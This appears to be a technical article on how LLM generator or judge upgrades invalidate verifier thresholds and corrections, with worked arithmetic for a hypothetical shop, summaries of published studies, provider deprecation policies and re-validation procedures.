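| Released automatically (score 0.7 or more) | 87,300 | 4,000 | 91,300 |
| Sent to human review (score below 0.7) | 2,700 | 6,000 | 8,700 |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

B makes half as many mistakes as A, but 4,000 of its mistakes reach customers each week, compared with 2,000 of A's. The escaped-error share rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

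Most of the metrics the shop normally watches look better with B. It scores 10 points higher on the offline test set, so it passes the release gate. The accepted share rises from 78% to 91.3%, and reviewers have 8,700 drafts to read instead of 22,000. They find 6,000 errors in the queue, down from 18,000. The extra escaped errors are among the released answers, which nobody at the shop reads.

Whether B breaks the shop's limits depends on their wording. The escaped-error share is still below 5%, although A's certificate did not guarantee that. But B's released errors make up 4% of all answers, which would break a 2.5% limit that A met.

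### The break-even point

The odds form of the escaped-error formula separates the generator's part from the verifier's:

odds that a released answer is correct = (1 − e)/e × t/f.

For A, this is 4 × 9.5 = 38 correct answers for each wrong one. For B, it is 9 × 2.4, or about 22. The upgrade more than doubled the first factor but cut the second to about a quarter of its old value. Setting B's odds equal to A's gives the break-even value of f:

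9 × 0.97/f = 38, so f ≈ 0.23.

If f is higher than that, a released answer is more likely to be wrong with B than with A. B releases more errors than A above a lower value, f = 0.20, because it releases more answers in total. If a released error costs as much as ten reviews, B's total cost exceeds A's only above f = 0.33, because B saves so many reviews. At f = 0.40, B is worse than A on all three measures.

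The more accurate the new generator is, the more of its mistakes the verifier can miss before the upgrade does harm. The table gives the highest f that does no harm for several error rates, with t = 0.97.

| New generator's error rate | No more released errors than with A | No higher escaped-error share | No higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
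| 5% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 2% | Any | Any | Any |

At an error rate of 2%, the shop could release every answer unchecked and still do no worse than with A.

### Why the old correction overstates B's accuracy

The shop might try to estimate B's accuracy with the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the t and f it measured on A's drafts:

estimated accuracy = (0.913 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 95.6%.

The true figure is 90%, so the uncorrected accepted share of 91.3% would have been closer. The correction allows for a new error rate but not for changes in t and f, which put the estimate off by

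[(new t − old t) × a + (new f − old f) × (1 − a)] / old J = (0.018 + 0.030) / 0.85 = 5.6 points.

If the old J were 0.14, the same changes in t and f would make the estimate 34 points too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a comparison of two models in which using one calibration for both led to a confident ranking with the worse model first.

You can't detect the mistake from the accepted share alone, because a generator that really was 95.6% accurate, with A's t and f, would also have 91.3% of its drafts accepted. It would release only about 435 errors a week, though, instead of 4,000.

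### When the verifier rejects good answers

An upgrade can also make the verifier reject more correct replies. Suppose the shop chooses generator C instead, which is as accurate as B but writes brief replies that don't quote the help pages. Because the verifier learned to rely on quotations, t falls to 0.75 while f stays at 0.10.

Only 1,000 errors a week now pass the threshold, but the share of drafts sent to review rises from 22% to 31.5%. Of those 31,500 drafts, 22,500 are correct. Using the old correction, the shop would estimate C's accuracy at 69% and might roll back an upgrade that had halved the error rate.

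This failure is easier to notice than B's because people read the drafts it affects. The share of correct drafts in the queue was 18% with A and is 71% with C.

### What a new threshold would do for B

At a threshold of 0.9, the verifier accepts 85% of B's correct drafts and 12% of its wrong ones. The table compares these rates with the other cases.

| Generator and threshold | t | f | Released errors per week | Escaped-error share | Sent to review | Cost per 100 answers |
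|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 22.0% | 42.0 |
| B at 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 4,000 | 4.4% | 8.7% | 48.7 |
| B at 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1,200 | 1.5% | 22.3% | 34.3 |
| C at 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 31.5% | 41.5 |

The better generator costs more than A with the old threshold but 18% less with the new one. Reviewers have about as much work under the new threshold as before.

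The best threshold changes because A's and B's drafts are not equally likely to be right at the same scores. About 93% of A's drafts with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 are right, compared with 79% of B's. The shop's cost rule requires a 90% chance of being right, so drafts in this range are worth releasing for A but not for B. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 takes about 5 extra reviews for each error avoided with B, compared with 15 with A.

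C costs almost as much as A because unnecessary reviews use up nearly all the savings from its higher accuracy. A lower threshold might help, but the shop would need labelled drafts from C to know how many more errors that threshold would let through.

### Five ways an upgrade affects a threshold

None of these failures requires any change in what customers ask. An upgrade can affect the threshold in five ways, often several at once.

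The simplest change is a new error rate. If B had A's t and f, only 1,000 errors a week would escape, or 1.2% of released answers, and the old correction would still work. The best threshold could still change, because reviewing more drafts is worth less when errors are rare. With A's t and f but an error rate of 2%, a threshold of 0.5 would cost 8.4 per 100 answers, slightly less than the 8.7 at 0.7.

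New kinds of mistake change f. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of obvious mistakes and 55% of plausible ones, as in the earlier example of checks in series. A's f of 0.10 then means it makes 18,000 obvious mistakes and 2,000 plausible ones a week. A higher f is not always a sign of harm. If an upgrade removed 10,000 of A's obvious mistakes and changed nothing else, f would rise to 0.15, but released errors would fall from 2,000 to 1,500 a week. B's f of 0.40 means it makes 3,000 obvious mistakes and 7,000 plausible ones a week, so B must be making plausible mistakes that A didn't.

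Case studies in *Variation in Verification* suggest how this happens. Weaker models tended to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models could miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, leaving the verifier no contradiction to find. At the shop, A might give two different refund deadlines in one answer, while B might apply the electronics rules to a kitchen appliance and explain them clearly.

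A new style or length can change t, f or both. Landesberg and Narayan point out that judges often reward longer, more elaborate answers regardless of quality. If a new generator writes longer answers, such a judge may give higher scores to both right and wrong ones. C's correct answers get lower scores because they are brief.

Some systems use the generator's own confidence as the score, so an upgrade changes both the answers and the scores. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) used cut-offs ranging from 10 to 39 for seven models on the same measure of uncertainty. Even a new prompt can have this effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), asking a model to reason step by step raised the risk of error at the old threshold to 20%, twice the limit, but asking for formal wording kept the risk within the limit.

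Finally, the upgrade may change a component that produces the score. Suppose a check compares an answer's embedding with that of the help page and requires a cosine similarity (a standard measure of closeness) of at least 0.8. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, although all six models ranked the pairs about equally well. Most of the difference therefore came from the models' scales, and converting each model's scores to a scale based on human ratings removed most of it.

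*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in a cache that reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A cut-off of 0.55 suited one embedding model. With another, randomly chosen pairs of questions averaged 0.69 to 0.76 in similarity, so the same cut-off would have matched nearly every pair.

The judge may change too, especially if it runs on the same rented model as the generator. OpenAI's *Moderation* warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its content-moderation scores, so customers may need to recalibrate rules that use those scores. The direction of the change is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that new versions of judges could mark essays more harshly or more leniently, with shifts of up to 133 points.

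A new threshold can't correct for every change in a judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three cases. If all the scores move but the drafts stay in the same order, a new threshold can restore the old decisions, but no threshold can if the order changes. If the judge gives nearly every draft the same score, as one new version did with 93% of research proposals, its scores are no longer useful for choosing between them.

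### When the old threshold is still sound

An exact program check remains sound after a generator upgrade if it covers the whole requirement. Suppose the assistant has to return the tracking number for a customer's order, and a program compares its answer with the number in the order record. The program accepts every correct number and rejects every wrong one, so t = 1 and f = 0 for any generator.

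A check that covers only part of the requirement gives no such assurance. For example, a program could confirm that a refund deadline appears in the shop's rules without confirming that it applies to the customer's product. If B makes more mistakes of that kind than A, f will rise even though the program has not changed.

An exact check can also reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied programs that compare mathematical answers with a known solution. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models. For example, they could fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples where the answer differed from the known solution only by a space or a plus sign before an infinity symbol. After an upgrade, such a check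 would still stop errors from getting through, but it could send many more correct answers to review.

For an imperfect verifier, the old threshold keeps the escaped-error share from rising if

new f / old f ≤ (new odds / old odds) × (new t / old t),

where the odds are those of a correct answer before the check. For B, the right-hand side is 2.25 × 1.02 = 2.3, so f could more than double without making the share worse, but it quadrupled. An upgrade that only removes obvious mistakes would meet the condition easily. So would one that leaves t and f alone and makes fewer errors. That does happen: when Landesberg and Narayan tested a calibration from one system on four others, it held for three and failed only for one designed to be unhelpful.

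If the condition holds, released answers are at least as reliable as before, but the threshold may no longer be the cheapest. The shop can't check the condition with A's labelled drafts, because the condition depends on B's values for the error rate, t and f.

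## Experiments on checks that face newer generators

The shop's figures for generators B and C are invented, so they aren't evidence of how much a real verifier's error rates change after a generator upgrade. The ideal experiment would keep a verifier and its threshold fixed, replace the generator with its successor, and have experts label outputs from both. Most researchers have instead compared generators that differ in family or size. They have also favoured questions with known answers, which make it easy to label thousands of responses.

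### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* makes the broadest comparison. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both generator and verifier. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning. Each generator answered every problem 64 times. Each verifier then judged eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the correct solution.

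A strong generator tends to fail on harder problems than a weak one, which could make its mistakes look harder to catch. The researchers therefore calculated f only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B (f = 0.32) but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B (f = 0.83). The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. t was mostly above 0.7 and rose only slightly as generators got stronger.

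To test whether weak models' surface errors explain this, the researchers had a separate model look for such errors in the generators' reasoning. Stronger generators made fewer, which fits the explanation, but the 15 models also differ in other ways, such as style and training data.

By the break-even condition, if f rose from 0.32 to 0.83, the escaped-error share would increase unless the odds of a correct answer also rose about 2.6-fold. For example, if the weaker generator were right half the time, the stronger one would have to be right about 72% of the time.

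Stronger generators often kept some of their lead after verification. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, verification reduced the gap between most pairs of weak and strong generators, typically by 30% to 50%. The shop's generators A and B are a more extreme case than most of these pairs, because B's released answers are worse than A's. An operator should expect verification to add less after an upgrade, but shouldn't assume that released answers will get worse.

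The stronger verifier, GPT-4o, caught more mistakes than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was weak, but its advantage shrank as generators improved. Verifiers also rejected more correct answers on hard problems, partly because they tried to solve the problems themselves and got them wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. If a better assistant encourages customers to ask harder questions, t could fall for that reason alone.

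These models are now old and mostly small. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the best generators of their time. The models wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

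The team then tested 29 verifiers on the same steps. Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two best, accepted about 88% of correct steps and 21% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 56% of wrong steps, GPT-4.1 86% and Llama 3.3 70B 90%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised open verifier, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on this one. The new benchmark had harder problems as well as stronger generators, so the drop can't be attributed to the generators alone.

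GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 served as both generators and verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest generator, with only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions. A generator's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch.

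Pandit and colleagues also found that when the three models checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models were detecting some real errors. A verifier may therefore not need to be as capable as the generator. Its reasoning effort can matter a great deal, however. Raising the effort setting of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its score for judging steps from 61 to 75.

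### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some operators train a judge on labelled examples instead of only writing instructions for it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a judge keeps working when newer models replace the ones that wrote its examples.

They treated a judge's input as a question drawn from one distribution and a response drawn from another. For the shop, a new product changes the questions, while a new generator changes the responses. Changing one distribution while keeping the other fixed shows which change worsens the judge's performance.

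The main test used DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Of the nine generators, the weak ones solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and a wrong response from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the better one. Singh and colleagues trained three open models as judges, each by three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate good verdicts, direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it bad verdicts to avoid, and the third method combines the two.

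All nine judges trained on weak generators' responses did worse on strong generators' responses. Retraining on strong generators' responses always improved performance on them. The gains were small with supervised fine-tuning and largest with DPO, where they reached 7.6 percentage points for a judge with 24 billion parameters and 4.3 points for one with 8 billion. The retraining gain is easier to interpret than the initial drop because the old and new judges were tested on the same pairs. The drop may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the weak and strong pairs.

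The reverse direction was easier. On the weak generators' responses, judges trained on strong responses did almost as well as judges trained on weak ones, and those trained with DPO sometimes did better. An operator could therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one and still use the new judge to grade the old generator, for example during a rollback. But the change of generator still affected these judges, which generally did worse on weak responses than on strong ones.

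For two of the three models, training the old judge further on strong responses worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions they had been trained on. If the shop introduced a product line and a new generator in the same week, it could not tell from a fall in the judge's accuracy which change had caused it.

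The results don't translate directly into a threshold. The judges chose between two responses, while the shop's verifier scores one draft at a time. The strong group contained larger models as well as newer ones. A shop that never trains its judge can still have a similar problem if the judge's prompt contains examples of generator A's mistakes.

### One judge and two generators

James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows both generator B's problem, mistakes that pass, and generator C's, correct answers that fail. Its test was much like an upgrade. Qwen 2.5 7B was the current generator, with answers labelled using experts' answer keys, and Gemma 3 12B was the challenger. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option.

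| Subject | Generator | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.8% | 60.5% | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6% | 65.2% | 0.09 |
| Engineering | Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 20.4% | 0.45 |
| Engineering | Gemma 3 12B | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.34 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.7% | 43.1% | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 12B | 88.7% | 49.1% | 0.40 |

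In biology, J fell to almost zero mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of the correct answers from Gemma, the new generator, as the shop's verifier does with C. The difference in f was small enough to be due to chance. In engineering, the problem was instead that the judge accepted clearly more of Gemma's wrong answers than of Qwen's, as the shop's verifier does with B.

Fiedler then compared the generators' accuracy in several ways. The shared correction applies the Rogan-Gladen formula with t and f measured only on Qwen's answers. The last column uses PPI++ with the same total number of labels, taken from both generators.

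| Subject | True gap (Gemma minus Qwen) | Judge's raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ with labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Engineering | +1.2 points | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 points | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the shared correction estimated that it was 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. An operator using that estimate would have confidently rejected the better model. In all three subjects, the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

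The arithmetic is simple. When both generators share one t and f, subtracting one corrected accuracy from the other cancels f in the numerator and leaves

corrected gap = raw gap / J = −12.7 / 0.38 ≈ −33 points.

The division is meant to recover a real difference that a noisy judge has shrunk. Here the raw gap arose because the judge graded Gemma's correct answers more harshly, and the division made that error 2.6 times as large.

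Measuring t and f separately for each generator removed the confident error in biology, but the resulting interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. J was near zero, so the formula was useless even with the right rates. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of +5.9 to +23.7 points missed the true gap. The judge was too poor for any of the corrections to work well.

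These findings are consistent with Lee and colleagues' proof that t and f can be shared if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That condition fails in biology, where t differs by 24 points between the two generators. It can hold elsewhere, as it mostly did when Landesberg and Narayan transferred a calibration.

Testing for a significant difference in J is not enough to check the condition. In mathematics, the 95% interval for that difference included zero, running from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction gave an interval from −15.6 to −3.0 points for the difference between two almost equally accurate models. Such checks are also imprecise when there are few wrong answers. Biology had about 240 calibration questions, and Gemma got only about a quarter of them wrong, so the interval for its f ran from about 51% to 79%.

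The failure was less severe with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The shared correction put the engineering gap at +2.9 points, close to the true +1.2, because the judge had underestimated both generators by similar amounts and its errors mostly cancelled. An operator cannot tell whether the errors have cancelled without labels from both generators.

### Verifiers that accept their own model's errors

The shop might also switch to a generator that uses the same model as its judge, perhaps because one provider offers a discount on both. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how such a match affects f.

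In one experiment, each of six open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected correct ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

To separate general leniency from a verifier's preference for its own errors, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how plausible each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written it. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

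Hiding the proposed answer usually didn't remove the shared mistake. When a model solved the question again without seeing its first wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases, apparently because it misread the image in the same way both times.

The effect can accumulate when a system uses the verifier's comments to revise an answer. After five rounds of answering and checking, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

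The 71.0% figure probably overstates the problem for other tasks. The models were small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and five models in a separate comparison accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The own-error effect is better supported because it appeared in all six models after the adjustments, but it may not hold for every strong model. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own mistakes, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's.

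### Confidence scores after further training

When a system uses the generator's own confidence as the verifier score, changing the generator can also change how well the verifier works. In *Alignment is not free*, mlin4589 (2025) described how the company Variance lost such a signal when it moved to GPT-4.1 mini. The writer suspected post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and cited OpenAI's finding that post-training had made GPT-4's confidence much less reliable. But the writer called this explanation "more of a hunch" in a discussion of the post. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one might lose the signal for a different reason.

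Controlled comparisons show that post-training can have this effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to several open models before and after post-training. Before post-training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with high confidence, at most 0.5% of its answers. Afterwards, the models assigned near-certain probabilities to many more of their errors. For Mistral NeMo 12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.7 to 26.4 points. A confidence threshold that stopped most of a model's errors before post-training would let many through afterwards.

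But an operator's upgrade normally replaces one post-trained model with another, so the change may be much smaller, and its direction is uncertain. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples raised the average log probability of most outputs, whether or not those outputs had improved. A fixed threshold on that score would accept more answers just because of the extra training.

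*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the opposite with a different training set. Its researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same tasks, which included judging its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 points after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Providers seldom disclose their training in such detail, so an operator can't predict from a new version's announcement whether its confidence scores will rise or fall.

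Confidence scores also depend on how the system asks for them. According to work cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. If the shop rewrote its software during an upgrade so that it presented drafts as the customer's text, the scores could fall even if the drafts were identical.

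### Successive versions of one model

Most of the generators compared so far differ from each other more than two successive versions of a product would. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B come from different developers, and Qwen3-32B is four times the size. A minor upgrade may therefore change f by much less than these experiments suggest. However, operators now use generators far stronger than most of those tested, and f tended to rise with generator strength. Customer-service mistakes also differ from mathematical ones, since a verifier can often look up a refund rule but has to work through a proof. The effect at the shop could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

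*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as scientific reviewers, notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A team that adopted each one would need its verification threshold to stay valid through an upgrade every month or two.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested thresholds across real model updates, including successive released versions. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, in two sets of nine.

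In the first set, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight tests. In the second set, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by at least half in one. The sets differed in both the kind of update and how the model received the prompt, so it is unclear from these results which updates are safest. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a week would then have about 15,000 false alarms a week instead of about 1,000.

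The probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Shire and Kim measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058. The scores had shifted while their order stayed almost the same, and AUROC can't reveal such a shift because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In wider tests on different layers of the models, a rule based mainly on AUROC caught 2% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule that estimated the new false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92%.

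This is strong evidence that a threshold can fail between versions, but the mechanism differs from generator B's. The probe reads the updated model's internal activity, so the update itself changes the score, even for the same prompt. An update can't directly change the score in this way when a judge reads only the text of an answer. Shire and Kim also cite concurrent work in which updates to already post-trained models moved a fixed threshold less than updates to base models did. Most product upgrades start from a post-trained model.

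Zhang and Yang kept the text fixed and upgraded the judge, giving the same machine-learning research proposals to successive versions of three open judges. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on proposals chosen for the test, but on a broader set the difference could have been due to chance. Both new judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors did, yet the list of the top 30% changed by 37% with Qwen and 39% with Gemma. Some of that turnover would occur between two runs of the same version. An operator that upgrades to a better judge could therefore find that the old threshold releases different answers.

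A newer judge isn't always better. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini Flash Lite's agreement with human grades of search results tended to improve over successive versions, but the Qwen models' agreement peaked with Qwen2.5-7B and then declined.

Results are mixed for detectors of hallucinations, which are invented or unsupported statements. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compared many detectors and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the model that wrote the text, with self-reported confidence varying especially widely. By contrast, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that detectors reading a model's internal signals behaved much the same on Qwen3.5-9B as on the older Qwen3-VL-8B. They also had the same weaknesses, such as relying heavily on how far into the answer a word appeared.

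That stability is in how well the detectors rank statements. Shire and Kim's probes likewise ranked prompts almost as well after an update as before. Stable ranking does not guarantee that a threshold carries over. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that could decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% differed more than threefold between models, and one small model lost 28.0 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold. The models' headline scores did not predict the size or direction of the change in false alarms.

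## Re-validating the checks when the generator changes

Re-validation means measuring a verifier again on a new generator's outputs, then keeping, moving or replacing its threshold. Suppose the shop plans to switch from generator A to generator B because A's provider is retiring it. The shop should begin re-validating while it can still run A, because a fair comparison requires both generators.

### Listing everything tuned on the old generator

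Several settings, including the release threshold, depend on A's behaviour. The shop should list them all, with the exact generator, judge and prompt used to set each one.

| Setting | Current value | Evidence behind it | After a switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | 0.7 | 500 labelled drafts from A | Needs labelled drafts from B |
| Correction for the judge's errors | t = 0.95, f = 0.10 | The same 500 drafts | Needs labelled drafts from B |
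| Judge's prompt | Includes examples of A's mistakes | Development cases | Needs a test on B's mistakes |
| Alarm for a fall in the accepted share | Centred on 78% | Records of A's traffic | Would miss a 10-point fall, because B's share starts at 91% |
| Rephrased questions as a warning sign | Catches 25% of wrong answers | 600 labelled answers from A | Needs labelled answers from B |
| Cut-off for unfamiliar questions | 1% of ordinary questions exceed it | Customers' questions | Still valid if the embedding model stays the same |

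In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) recommends keeping a record like this for every result an evaluator plans to report. A new record is needed whenever the prompt, a label's definition, the judge, the set of models or the sampling method changes.

### Pinning versions and planning for retirement

Pinning a version means calling a model by a name that always refers to the same weights. It lets the operator decide when to re-validate, but only until the provider retires that version. The table is based on OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's changelog and model list for the Gemini API.

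| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent example | Later requests for the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 | Fail on the standard API |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 | Fail |
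| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 3.7 Flash: release on 13 August 2026, replacement on 8 October | May go to a newer model |

An operator may not always get the notice it expects before a model is retired. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it normally promises. Anthropic promised at least six months in an earlier version of *Model Deprecations* and now promises 60 days. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud.

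Automatic routing is harder to notice than a shutdown. Since 8 October 2026, requests that name Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Google tells developers that stable models "usually don't change". On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. The error interrupts the service, but customers don't receive answers from an untested generator. Where the API reports which version produced a response, the operator should log the version and raise an alarm when it changes.

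Pinning doesn't hold everything around the weights constant either. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but says that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Settings can disappear too. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature, and Google deprecated that setting in July. A shop that ran its judge at temperature 0 to keep scores steady would have to score some drafts several times on the newer API to measure how much the scores now vary.

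Sixty days is too short for some checks a shop may want, such as the two-month comparison of refund disputes after a release, so the shop should test a successor when it comes out instead of waiting for a retirement notice. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for most active models, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program can check it every day.

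### Running both generators on the same requests

Next, the shop takes a random sample of recent requests, say 2,000, along with their help pages and order records. It runs A and B on every request, then changes one component at a time, as GitHub's team did, to trace the effect of each.

| Run | Generator | Assistant's prompt | Judge | Comparison with the run above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Old | Old | Baseline; a repeat run measures the noise |
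| 2 | B | Old | Old | Effect of the generator |
| 3 | B | New | Old | Effect of the prompt |
| 4 | B | New | New | Effect of the judge |

Most of the labels should go to the final combination, because customers will get it and the effects of the separate changes may not simply add up. For example, a prompt written for A may work badly with B.

Run 4 takes little work, since the new judge only has to rescore the drafts from run 3. Experts' labels on those drafts remain valid, because whether a draft is right doesn't depend on which judge reads it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an operator can replace a judge without new human labels if it runs the new judge on answers that already have them. A new generator writes different answers, so it needs new labels. The shop should also store A's drafts, scores and labels before the shutdown, since it can't produce them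 afterwards.

Verifiers with several stages need separate counts for each stage. Crayton's automatic scorer used fixed rules for clear responses and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. In this design, a new generator could change f by writing more ambiguous answers, even if both stages worked as before.

Crayton's experiment shows why the comparison needs checking as well as the scorer's overall accuracy. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. The scorer's overall F1 was high, at 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But on 300 matched pairs, the message expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer and only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, a gap of 7.0 points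 (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so this gap measures disagreement between two automatic graders. The earlier comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that the same distortion can arise when comparing two generators.

### The transport audit

A transport audit, proposed by Landesberg and Narayan, tests whether a calibration built on one generator gives the right average for another. The shop would carry it out in four steps:

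1. Use A's labelled drafts to find how often drafts with each score are right.
2. Apply those rates to the scores of B's drafts to predict B's accuracy.
3. Have experts label a random sample of B's drafts, and average the difference between each label and its prediction.
4. If that average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, recalibrate on B's drafts or decline to report an accuracy for B.

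Landesberg and Narayan tested the audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of an assistant. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and GPT-5 supplied reference labels from 0 to 1 in place of human experts. They built the calibration on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the audit on a rerun of the same model, on the same model with a different system prompt, and on the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a version designed to give poor, confusing answers, where the calibrated scores overstated quality by an average of 0.31.

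These results suggest that a calibration can remain valid after some ordinary changes. They are weaker evidence that the audit would catch a subtle failure, since a deliberately unhelpful assistant is an extreme case. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions, and the calibrated scores overstated their quality by a smaller but statistically significant 6.5 points. This is another reason to repeat the audit if the generator and judge will share a model.

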